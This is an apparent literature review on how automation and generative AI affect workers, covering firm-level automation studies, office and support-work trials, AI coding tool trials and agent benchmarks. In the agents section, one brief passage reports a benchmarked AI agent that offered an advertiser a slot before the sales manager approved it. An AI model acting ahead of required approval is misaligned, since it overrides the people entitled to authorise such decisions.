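A firm can hire more people overall and still dismiss some of its existing workers. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) follow individual Dutch workers whose employers automated. Over five years, those already at the firm lose an average total of 9 percent of one year's earnings, or €3,600 for someone earning €40,000 a year.

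A Dutch government survey asks firms how much they pay outside specialists for automation. A 2020 draft of a study by Bessen and colleagues describes data on 35,567 firms from 2000 to 2016. They count a firm as automating when this spending, as a share of the firm's costs, jumps to at least three times its usual level. They then compare people who had worked at an automating firm for at least three years with similar people at firms that automated five or more years later. Both groups work for firms that automate at some point, which removes much of the bias from comparing growing firms with stagnant ones.

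In the draft, the total loss is slightly higher, at 10 percent, and comes mostly from time out of work. In the fifth year, 12.5 percent of the workers still at automating firms left, compared with 8.8 percent in the comparison group. Over five years, workers at automating firms spent an average of 13 more days without a job. If all of that time fell on one worker in twenty, each of them would be out of work for almost nine months. Daily pay for those in work hardly changed, and benefits replaced only about 15 percent of the lost earnings.

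Newer staff had no such losses, perhaps because employers had hired them with the new system in mind. The losses were larger for older workers and for those with a mid-level education. This is more consistent with machines replacing routine work than with technology simply helping people more the more educated they are. However, according to the draft, Dutch records give education for only a small and unrepresentative group of workers, so the education pattern is less certain than the average loss.

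Bessen and colleagues find no comparable losses when firms invest heavily in computers. These figures cover hardware but not software, so they do not show that software is harmless.

These studies provide little evidence on workflow software, which passes documents from one step to the next. A related kind, robotic process automation, copies information between programs much as a clerk would with a mouse and keyboard. None of the Norwegian, Finnish or Dutch studies measures the effect of either by itself. The Dutch automation figures would include a contractor's bill for software that reads invoices, but would combine it with spending on self-service tills and warehouse systems.

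Studies of industries do not separate workflow software from other technology either. In the American data that Autor reproduces, robots account for 18 percent of the differences between industries in how labour's share changed, while specialised software and dedicated machinery together account for 32 percent. Software may explain some of that 32 percent, but machinery could explain most of it.

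### Robots and local employment

Studies of whole areas can capture jobs lost at competing firms as well as jobs gained at adopters. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compare American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They find that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

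If 60 percent of people have a job, there are 1,000 workers in a population of about 1,670, and the employment effect is roughly 3.3 jobs per robot. According to MIT Sloan, this adds up to about 400,000 jobs across the country, and the effect is larger within the areas that install the robots. The national total is less certain than the local comparison because the researchers need further assumptions to estimate it. Comparing two areas does not measure how much people elsewhere gain from cheaper cars, for example.

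Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the areas most exposed to robots after 1990 had followed much the same trends as others before then, which suggests that they were not already declining. In the 2017 version of *Robots and Jobs*, they also separate the effect of robots from the effects of imports from China and Mexico, moving work abroad, and other information technology.

In cities that lost telephone operator jobs, other employers hired the next generation of young women. But in areas that adopted robots, new jobs did not fully replace the old ones. The fall in average wages fits the task model better than the standard model of skill bias.

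### Why adopters can grow while total employment falls

Firms that buy automation technology usually grow faster than other firms, yet American areas with more robots lost jobs. This may be because adopters take business from their rivals. Suppose two firms supply all the chairs in a market, and each employs 100 people who make ten chairs apiece. Firm A cuts its prices after buying a machine that raises its output to 12.5 chairs per worker.

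| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 1,000 chairs, 100 workers | 1,500 chairs, 120 workers |
| Firm B | 1,000 chairs, 100 workers | 600 chairs, 60 workers |
| Both firms | 2,000 chairs, 200 workers | 2,100 chairs, 180 workers |

If an industry has two firms of equal size, and employment rises by 20 percent at firm A, which adopts a machine, and falls by 40 percent at firm B, which does not, the industry loses a tenth of its jobs. A study that used B as the comparison would still estimate that the machine raised A's employment growth by 60 percentage points.

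Choosing a better comparison firm solves only part of the problem. Comparing A with an unaffected chair maker in another country gives an estimate of 20 percent. That is the true effect on employment at A, but employment in the industry as a whole fell. If B still sold only 600 chairs, A would need to sell 1,750 to keep all 200 jobs between them. That would require the market to grow by 17.5 percent, but it grew by only 5 percent.

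*Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups* describes the same mechanism, in which adopters win market share and competing firms may lose both productivity and jobs. It is uncertain how much of the growth at Finnish grant winners came from taking business from rivals. Unsuccessful applicants grew slightly faster than similar firms that had not applied, so the 23 percent estimate does not come from comparing winners with shrinking firms. But unsuccessful applicants may not compete with the winners. If a piston maker won a grant, for example, the growth of an unsuccessful applicant that makes window frames is little evidence of what happened to other piston makers.

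Some evidence suggests that the harm to Finnish rivals was limited. Officials rejected some applications they thought would damage local competition, and Hirvonen and colleagues find little evidence that the grants affected other firms. The winners' prices also seem to have risen by about 30 percent, whereas firm A won its customers by cutting prices. However, the price data cover few firms, and the estimate for exports is too imprecise to rule out a fall. Firms can also take customers from rivals by improving their products. Because winners became more likely to export, some of those rivals may have been abroad, and their job losses would not appear in Finnish records.

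The other explanation is that growing firms are more likely to adopt automation. Suppose a firm with 100 workers has enough orders to grow to 130, but it buys a machine and grows to only 120. Compared with a firm that stays at 100, it appears to have gained 20 jobs from the machine, even though the machine reduced its employment by ten.

The Dutch data contain signs of this. In the 2020 draft of *Firm-Level Automation*, by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, employment grows about 2 percent a year faster at firms that automate at some point than at firms that do not. But their employment growth slows markedly around the time they automate, both in manufacturing and elsewhere. The draft also cites a study by Bonfiglioli and colleagues, who, once they used methods designed to deal with this problem, found that employment fell at firms that adopted robots. Faster growth at adopters is therefore weak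 evidence that automation creates jobs, even at the adopters themselves.

### Skill bias between firms

Competition between firms can also hide skill bias. Suppose chair makers A and B each employ 100 people, and graduates make up 40 percent of the staff at A and 20 percent at B. If A grows to 120 workers and B shrinks to 60 without either firm changing its mix, A gains eight graduates and B loses eight, so the industry still employs 60 graduates. The number of other workers falls from 140 to 120. A study of either firm's skill mix would find no change, even though the whole net loss of jobs fell on people without degrees.

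Hirvonen and colleagues checked for this effect in Finland. Firms that won grants employed a moderately larger share of graduates than firms that never applied, and they also grew faster. But industries that invested more in machinery did not raise their share of graduates faster than other industries did. The evidence of skill bias from machinery is therefore weak between firms as well as within them.

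Spending on information technology, by contrast, was higher in Finnish firms with more graduates, and industries that spent more on software and computers increased their share of graduates significantly faster. These are correlations, and firms may buy software because they already employ graduates who can use it. In Norway, too, firms with more graduates and more computers adopted broadband sooner. But firms did not decide when broadband reached their municipality, and graduates' pay rose after it arrived, so at least part of the link between information technology and demand for graduates is probably causal.

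## Trials of generative AI on office work

Most trials of generative AI, software that produces text or code on request, have found that the weakest performers gain most. This is the opposite of the pattern in Norway, where broadband made graduates more productive and the least educated workers slightly less productive. But the AI trials measure how fast and how well people do a piece of work, whereas the Norwegian study also measured pay and employment. The trials also vary a lot in realism, from short exercises for people recruited online to studies of tools that employees used for months.

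### Set tasks

In an early experiment published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT for the second. Those with ChatGPT took an average of 17 minutes on that task, compared with 27 for those without it. Their average grade was also higher, at 4.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.8.

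ChatGPT also made the grades more equal. In the control group, someone who scored one point higher than a colleague on the first task scored about 0.41 points higher on the second. With ChatGPT, the difference was 0.14 points. People with low first grades gained one or two points, while people with high first grades kept their grades and finished sooner.

The gap in grades narrowed largely because participants were handing in writing by the same program, ChatGPT, instead of their own. A third of those with access said they submitted its text unedited. Those who edited it were active for only about three minutes after pasting it in, and the extra time did not improve their grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark raw ChatGPT output, which scored as well as the work of participants who used it. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether this is evidence that ChatGPT helps such workers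 or that it could replace them.

The tasks suited ChatGPT because they required clear, generic prose and no knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT in their jobs said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

All of these participants had been to college, so the experiment could not test whether AI narrows the gap between graduates and other workers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. The higher-education group had completed more than half of a course after high school, while the lower-education group had completed less than half of one or had never started. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources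 of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Without AI, the higher-education group scored 0.55 standard deviations above the lower-education group. With AI, the difference was 0.14. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, a random member of the higher-education group would outscore a random member of the lower-education group about 65 percent of the time without AI and 54 percent with it. The lower-education group with AI scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the higher-education group without it.

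Lower-education and higher-education users each sent the AI assistant about three messages. In the figures that Autor reproduces, 70 percent of lower-education users copied its text in full, compared with 60 percent of higher-education users, who also gave it more specific instructions.

Participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Lower-education participants who had used the assistant scored slightly higher than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations, so they had learned something rather than only handing over the work. But they were still 0.20 standard deviations behind the higher-education participants who had also had AI. Heavy users of the assistant did well on the main task regardless of effort, but only those who had put in a lot of effort did much better on the follow-up. This comparison is weaker evidence, because participants chose how hard to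 work.

This is the most direct evidence against skill bias, because it measures skill by schooling, as studies of the college premium do. However, the task required no specialist training. Someone who never studied accounting might write a good business email with AI but be unable to tell whether an AI-prepared tax return is correct.

### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

A more realistic test gives employees tasks from their own trade. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with AI completed 12 percent more of the tasks and worked 25 percent faster than those without it, and human graders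 scored their answers about 32 percent higher.

The percentage gain in quality depends on who grades the answers. When GPT-4 graded them, using AI raised scores by about 1.2 to 1.3 points out of ten, nearly as much as when humans did. But GPT-4 gave everyone higher marks than the human graders did, including people who worked without AI, so a similar gain in points was a smaller percentage gain, at 17 to 19 percent.

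The weaker consultants seemed to gain more. Cruces and colleagues cite improvements of about 43 percent for those who scored in the bottom half on an earlier task and 17 percent for those in the top half. These figures compare each half with its own earlier scores. People who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without AI, so the figures probably exaggerate how much the gap between the halves narrowed. Noy and Zhang's result is more reliable on this point because their control group had the same chance to recover from a bad first attempt.

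The other half of the consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise an imaginary chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without guidance.

| | Correct answers | Average time | Rating for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
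| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with a short introduction to using it | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants who used AI worked faster and wrote answers that read better, but they were wrong more often. A manager who judged them by speed and presentation would have concluded that AI had helped. The introduction to using GPT-4 had slightly improved the quality of the shoe work, but on this task the group that received it did worst. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

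The researchers picked a task that GPT-4 failed, so the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The more lasting finding is that people who knew this kind of work well often failed to notice that the AI was wrong.

### Assistants in daily use

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) measures how an AI assistant affected 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. The assistant, built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, suggested replies during customer chats, which staff could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the study could compare workers who had it with those still waiting. Access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 percent on average and by about 30 percent for the less skilled and less experienced. Workers with two months' experience and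 the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled and experienced became a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

In this case, workers seem to have learned from the tool. Weaker staff began to write more like the best staff. When technical faults interrupted the suggestions, workers still did better than they had before they had the assistant, especially those who had followed its advice closely. Workers do not always learn this way. Autor cites a study of four Polish clinics in which doctors started using AI for some colonoscopies, and their rate of detecting growths in colonoscopies without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI.

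The best support staff followed the AI's suggestions more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that future versions of the AI may be worse at solving new problems if the best workers contribute fewer solutions of their own.

In early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a randomized trial of a similar assistant with 5,940 support workers, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9 percent, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1 percent, or about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes.

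The effect was small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that full use would cut the time spent identifying the problem by about 28 percent, but chat length by only about 4 percent. The assistant mainly helped at the start of the chat, and identifying the problem takes only about 36 seconds, so doing it faster shortens the chat very little. The staff also had a searchable library of standard replies already, and the procedures for solving problems were fairly standardised. These differences may explain why the gain was much smaller than at the software company.

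Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change.

At Alibaba, the weakest workers gained most in both speed and ratings. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These workers often handled several chats at once, and when they used AI they stayed away from each chat for longer. The gap between workers therefore narrowed partly because the best ones got worse. An unusually good month before the trial can't explain this decline, because they were compared with equally good workers who had no assistant.

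### Email and meetings

Most office workers do many kinds of work, unlike support staff, who spend their day on one. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Each firm gave a randomly chosen group of these workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but not all the results favour the tool.

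| Hours a week | Average before the trial | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |

The last column covers people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks because the firm had given them access. Many others hardly used it. The average worker with a licence used it in 41 percent of weeks, and firm averages ranged from 6 to 75 percent. A worker's employer explained more of the variation in use than the type of work they had been doing before.

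Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they did a similar amount of email work in less time. Regular users also gained about four hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day with no email activity. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because spending less time on email tends to create more such blocks, whatever people do in them.

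People used Copilot most in meetings, but meetings didn't become shorter. Dillon and colleagues find more support for the explanation that workers can change how they handle their inboxes by themselves but need their colleagues' agreement to change meetings. Another explanation is that people made more use of meetings once AI could take notes, which offset any time it saved. The study found few changes in the kinds of meetings people attended, which counts against this explanation.

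If coordination is the obstacle, the tool should affect meetings more where more colleagues have it. Dillon and colleagues found no clear sign of this. But the trial is a weak test of what happens when a whole office changes how it works, because even in the half of the sample with more licensed colleagues, an average of only 37 percent of close coworkers had a licence.

### Agents that carry out whole assignments

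The assistants in these trials offered text to a person, who decided what to do with it. AI agents carry out a series of steps themselves. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. These figures reflect what people ask agents to do, so they don't show how much useful work the agents finish.

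Trials of agents are at an earlier stage than trials of assistants. In August 2024 Alibaba randomly gave 302 of 647 support workers a system that could handle certain customer chats by itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that these workers supervised the AI's chats and handled the rest themselves. This changes the job more than an assistant does, because workers supervise some chats instead of handling them.

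In another experiment, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired people with either another person or an AI agent. The agent could do everything in the shared workspace that a human partner could. According to an early report, Bloomberg Government's *AI Agents Make Humans More Productive, MIT Researchers Say* (2025), people working with AI were 60 percent more productive, partly because they sent 23 percent fewer social messages.

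This kind of gain needs careful interpretation because the agent replaces a second person. Suppose two people together write ten advertisements a day, while one person and an agent write eight. Output per person rises from five to eight, or 60 percent, even though total output falls. An employer could still benefit, but productivity rises because one person is employed instead of two.

In the newest evidence on whole assignments, *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents without human workers in 100 simulated workdays across 60 occupations, with other AI models playing their colleagues. The best agent completed 84 percent of the tasks correctly at least once in three attempts, but only 50 percent all three times. In one task, it played a television programming director and offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. On average, agents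 passed 93 percent of the checks on technical work, but only 61 percent of those that required discretion and fairness in dealing with other people.

These success rates are probably lower than they would be on typical office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four AI models had failed. When 54 professionals did the same workdays, the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion.

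### Have these tools reversed skill bias?

Generative AI has narrowed performance gaps within a single occupation in several settings. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites an experiment in which the weakest law students did much better in their exams with AI, while the strongest did worse. AI can also narrow gaps between specialisms. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) found that professionals who used AI proposed balanced solutions whatever their background.

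But more capable people sometimes gain more from AI, and Cruces and colleagues list several such cases. In a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, average revenue and profits did not change, because owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. In a university debating competition, the better debaters gained more. Some studies of programmers also find larger gains for more experienced programmers.

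The difference in results may depend on how much judgement people need to use the AI's answer. A support worker can send a good suggested reply with one click, and Noy and Zhang's participants could submit ChatGPT's text almost unchanged. A business owner who gets ten reasonable-sounding ideas still has to pick one that suits the business, and a debater has to use an argument against a live opponent. This explanation fits most of the results, but no trial has varied only the need for judgement.

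Even if AI consistently narrowed the performance gap on a shared task, it would not necessarily favour junior workers overall. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that juniors and seniors do different tasks. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to draft a legal memo by half for a junior lawyer and by a quarter for a partner. A trial of memo writing would find that the junior gains more. But if drafting takes up 80 percent of the junior's day and 10 percent of the partner's, the firm would need 40 percent fewer junior hours and only 2.5 percent fewer partner hours to do the same work.

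A narrower gap in performance does not necessarily mean a narrower gap in pay. Autor uses a version of the task model with low-, middle- and high-skilled workers, in which a tool helps the middle group most at easier tasks. The middle group then takes work mainly from the group below, so the lowest-paid workers fall further behind the middle. In a different model, where each position needs one person and firms cannot divide up its tasks, the same tool mostly hurts the people at the top, because others become closer substitutes for them. Two labour markets could therefore have the same trial results but opposite changes in inequality.

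The trials have reversed a common finding about earlier computers, that they help more skilled workers most. The Argentine experiment suggests that this reversal can extend to differences in schooling. But trials on shared tasks cannot show whether AI favours skilled workers across a whole economy.

### Advisers and independent workers

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, propose that AI can narrow or widen gaps, depending on whether it only gives advice or can also work independently. In their model, people with less knowledge do the everyday work and pass the problems they cannot solve to people with more.

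Suppose problems are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1, and each person works on one a day. A newcomer with knowledge of 0.5 can solve half of them. An expert with knowledge of 1 can solve them all, but helping a newcomer takes her half a day. Each newcomer needs help every other day on average, so one expert can support four newcomers, and together they solve four problems a day. Working separately, the five would solve three. How they divide the gain depends on how scarce experts are. If each newcomer earns the value of 0.6 problems a day, the expert earns the value of 1.6.

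Ide and Talamàs then consider AI that can work independently. They assume that computing power is plentiful, so some AI always works alone, and a firm must pay what the AI would earn alone. If the AI's knowledge is 0.5, it costs 0.5 a day, and no firm will pay a newcomer more than that. The expert can instead supervise four AI workers, which solve four problems and cost 2, so she keeps 2.

If the AI's knowledge is 0.9, it can also advise newcomers. One AI adviser supports four of them, and after they split its cost of 0.9, each earns about 0.68. The expert can supervise 20 AI workers, because each needs her help one day in ten, and she again keeps 2.

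Finally, suppose the same AI can only give advice. Some computing power then goes unused, so the advice is free. Newcomers solve 90 percent of problems and keep everything they earn. The expert has no AI workers to supervise, and nobody needs to pay for her help, so she works alone and earns 1.

| | Newcomer earns | Expert earns |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Independent AI, knowledge 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
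| Independent AI, knowledge 0.9 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| AI that only advises, knowledge 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

AI that only gives advice is best for newcomers, while AI that can work independently is best for experts. Total output is higher with independent AI because no computing power stands idle. In the full model, which includes people at every level of knowledge, those who know about as much as an independent AI lose from its arrival. The most knowledgeable also lose once the AI can solve every problem they can.

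Ide and Talamàs argue that the trials found narrower gaps between workers because they tested AI as an adviser, and that AI used as a co-worker widens those gaps. As evidence for the second claim, they cite a study of job advertisements, in which postings for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT's release while those for executives rose. In their view, firms already treat AI more as a basic co-worker than as an adviser.

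Autor calls the model "formally elegant" but "profoundly reductive", and considers its relevance unclear. The trials partly support this doubt. The model puts knowledge on a single scale, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. But GPT-4 did well at designing and marketing a shoe and misled consultants on a brand analysis of similar difficulty. The model also doesn't account for advice that is wrong but convincing, which is what made those consultants perform worse.

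The Kenyan experiment is a more direct problem for Ide and Talamàs's model, because the AI there only gave advice, yet the weaker entrepreneurs lost and the stronger ones gained. At Alibaba, an AI adviser made the best workers' service worse, whereas in the model, advice that an expert doesn't need has no effect. Whether AI works independently may still matter a great deal for pay, but it cannot alone determine who gains. A fair test would give similar workers the same AI in advisory and independent forms, and Ide and Talamàs call for studies that separate the two.

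### Demand, hiring and the time saved

In most of these trials, someone other than the worker decides how much work there is. Noy and Zhang set each participant the same number of tasks, and the trial with consultants did not require anyone to sell the shoes they designed. In customer support, the amount of work depends mainly on how often customers have problems. If customers have problems as often as before and workers resolve 15 percent more issues per hour, the company needs about 13 percent fewer hours of work. It might instead use those hours to offer longer opening times or more thorough help, but the productivity figure doesn't measure how the company uses the time saved.

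Trials also tend to end before employers change their hiring. Alibaba gave its assistant to all support workers the day after the four-week trial ended, and did the same with its independent system after 17 days. After that, no group without AI remained for comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a longer period but had no data on wages, the company's total demand for labour or the skills of the people it hired. They note that a firm whose novices become more productive might hire more novices or try to replace them with better AI.

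How workers use the freed time is just as uncertain. Dillon and colleagues found that workers spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, but found no clear increase in the number of documents they completed. Workers may have used the time to think, do other work or rest. For 100 workers, the saving adds up to 130 hours a week, or a little over three full-time jobs. But no single job has disappeared, so the firm can save three salaries only if it moves tasks between people until three jobs have no tasks left.

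## Trials of AI coding tools

Programmers store their code in systems that log every change, so researchers can follow their work from a typed line to a finished product. A programmer submits a proposed change to a project's code, called a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before someone merges it into the project. But researchers disagree about what to count. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants, while a typical study used about five.

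### Code assistants at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines randomised trials at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials, run in 2022 and 2023, tested GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested completions for the code a developer was typing. Developers who used it completed 26 percent more pull requests a week, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent.

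| Company | Developers analysed | Effect of use on pull requests | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% |

Only the Microsoft result is clearly different from zero on its own. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42 percent of the participants. The result of that trial, a fall of 39 percent, was very imprecise, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21 percent.

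These figures apply to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. Many did not take up the offer, and at Microsoft only 8.5 percent of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Over the first 29 weeks there, offering Copilot raised pull requests by about 4 percent on average, counting developers who never used it, but this increase could be due to chance.

At Microsoft, Copilot raised pull requests by 40 percent among junior developers and 7 percent among senior ones. The increase was 39 percent among developers newer to the company and 13 percent among those who had been there longer. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both match the pattern among customer-support workers.

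The number of pull requests can also rise because developers split their work into smaller pieces or check it less. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a slightly larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, which suggests that quality did not fall there. But at Accenture, the rate at which code compiled successfully fell by about 17 percent.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

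METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, avoided this problem by having developers list their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one.

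Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists had forecast a cut of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts had forecast 38 percent.

This does not necessarily contradict the company trials. METR's developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. An assistant helps less when a developer already knows the code well, and at Microsoft, too, the gains seemed smaller for longer-serving staff. Most of METR's developers worked with the AI code editor Cursor during the trial, but fewer than half of all the developers had used it before.

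A trial of sixteen people using the models of early 2025 is poor evidence about today's coding tools. The gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured still matters, because much of the newer evidence consists of people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the results were an unreliable guide to how much AI helped. METR (2026) nevertheless published the estimates:

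| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI.

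Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to three hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34 percent. If she keeps the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10 percent, even if they randomise the other six properly.

METR had also reduced its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Agents made tasks harder to time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and struggled to say how long each task had taken.

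METR could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person always or never uses AI. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks to avoid doing them without AI, but even fewer might agree to join. The Microsoft trial of Copilot had already ended early because developers in the control group sought access. As AI becomes more useful, the people who benefit most from it become harder to study in randomised trials.

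Not all of the missing tasks represent time savings, however. If AI cuts a task from 20 hours to 2, but the developer would never have spent 20 hours on it, AI has let her do something she previously did not think worth the time rather than saved her 18 hours.

### Studies of coding agents without a trial

Researchers can also compare developers without asking anyone to give up AI. Early in 2026, Microsoft's engineers could use two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers who were using one of them in the second week of January. It used the records of colleagues who never used either tool to estimate how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents. Over almost four months, the adopters merged 24 percent more than that estimate,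 with an interval of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. Engineers already had older AI assistants, so this is the gain from agents on top of any gain from those assistants.

The adopters chose to use the agents, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. To check, the researchers pretended that adoption had happened in October 2025 and found no gain, so the adopters were probably not already improving faster than their colleagues before they adopted the agents. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools.

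In weeks when mid-level engineers used an agent on three days, they merged about 21 percent more pull requests than in weeks when they didn't use one. The increase was larger for both junior engineers and senior managers. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall estimate, because people may use agents more in weeks when their work is easier.

In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of these developers and found that the share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

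The title overstates the evidence. These developers were already merging more than nine in ten of their pull requests, so a better model could raise that share only slightly. In a sample that Hua checked, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it in 95 percent of cases, mostly without anyone else's approval. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who did not, but the interval of −4.9 to +10.2 percent includes gains large enough to be useful. Hua compares stronger and weaker AI models, so the study does not measure what developers would lose without any AI.

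### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

AI's effect on speed can differ from its effect on the value of work, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. She did that task ten times as fast, but if the chart is only as useful as what she normally produces in an hour and a half, she produced 1.5 times as much value as usual in that hour.

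Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, although its own staff and their contacts were much more likely to. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest increases in value. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

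METR also tried to estimate time savings without relying on people's impressions. It took 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven members of its technical staff and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Dividing that estimate by the time staff actually spent gave a time-savings factor between 1.5 and 13. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds, because people choose to use AI where it helps and take on extra tasks they would otherwise skip. In a small check on one person's work, such extra tasks accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated time without AI.

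Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of their working days contained changes that would have taken an engineer at least 24 hours by hand, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI also considers its estimates an upper bound on the time saved. Three AI models made the estimates, and for a typical pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

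Most people also do work that AI doesn't speed up. If someone spends four hours a day coding and four in meetings, and AI makes the coding four times as fast, the total gain is 2.5 times by METR's arithmetic, because they now do in a day what would have taken 20 hours before. That assumes four times as much code is four times as valuable. If the job needs code and meetings in the same proportions as before, the old day's work now takes five hours, and the gain is only 1.6 times.

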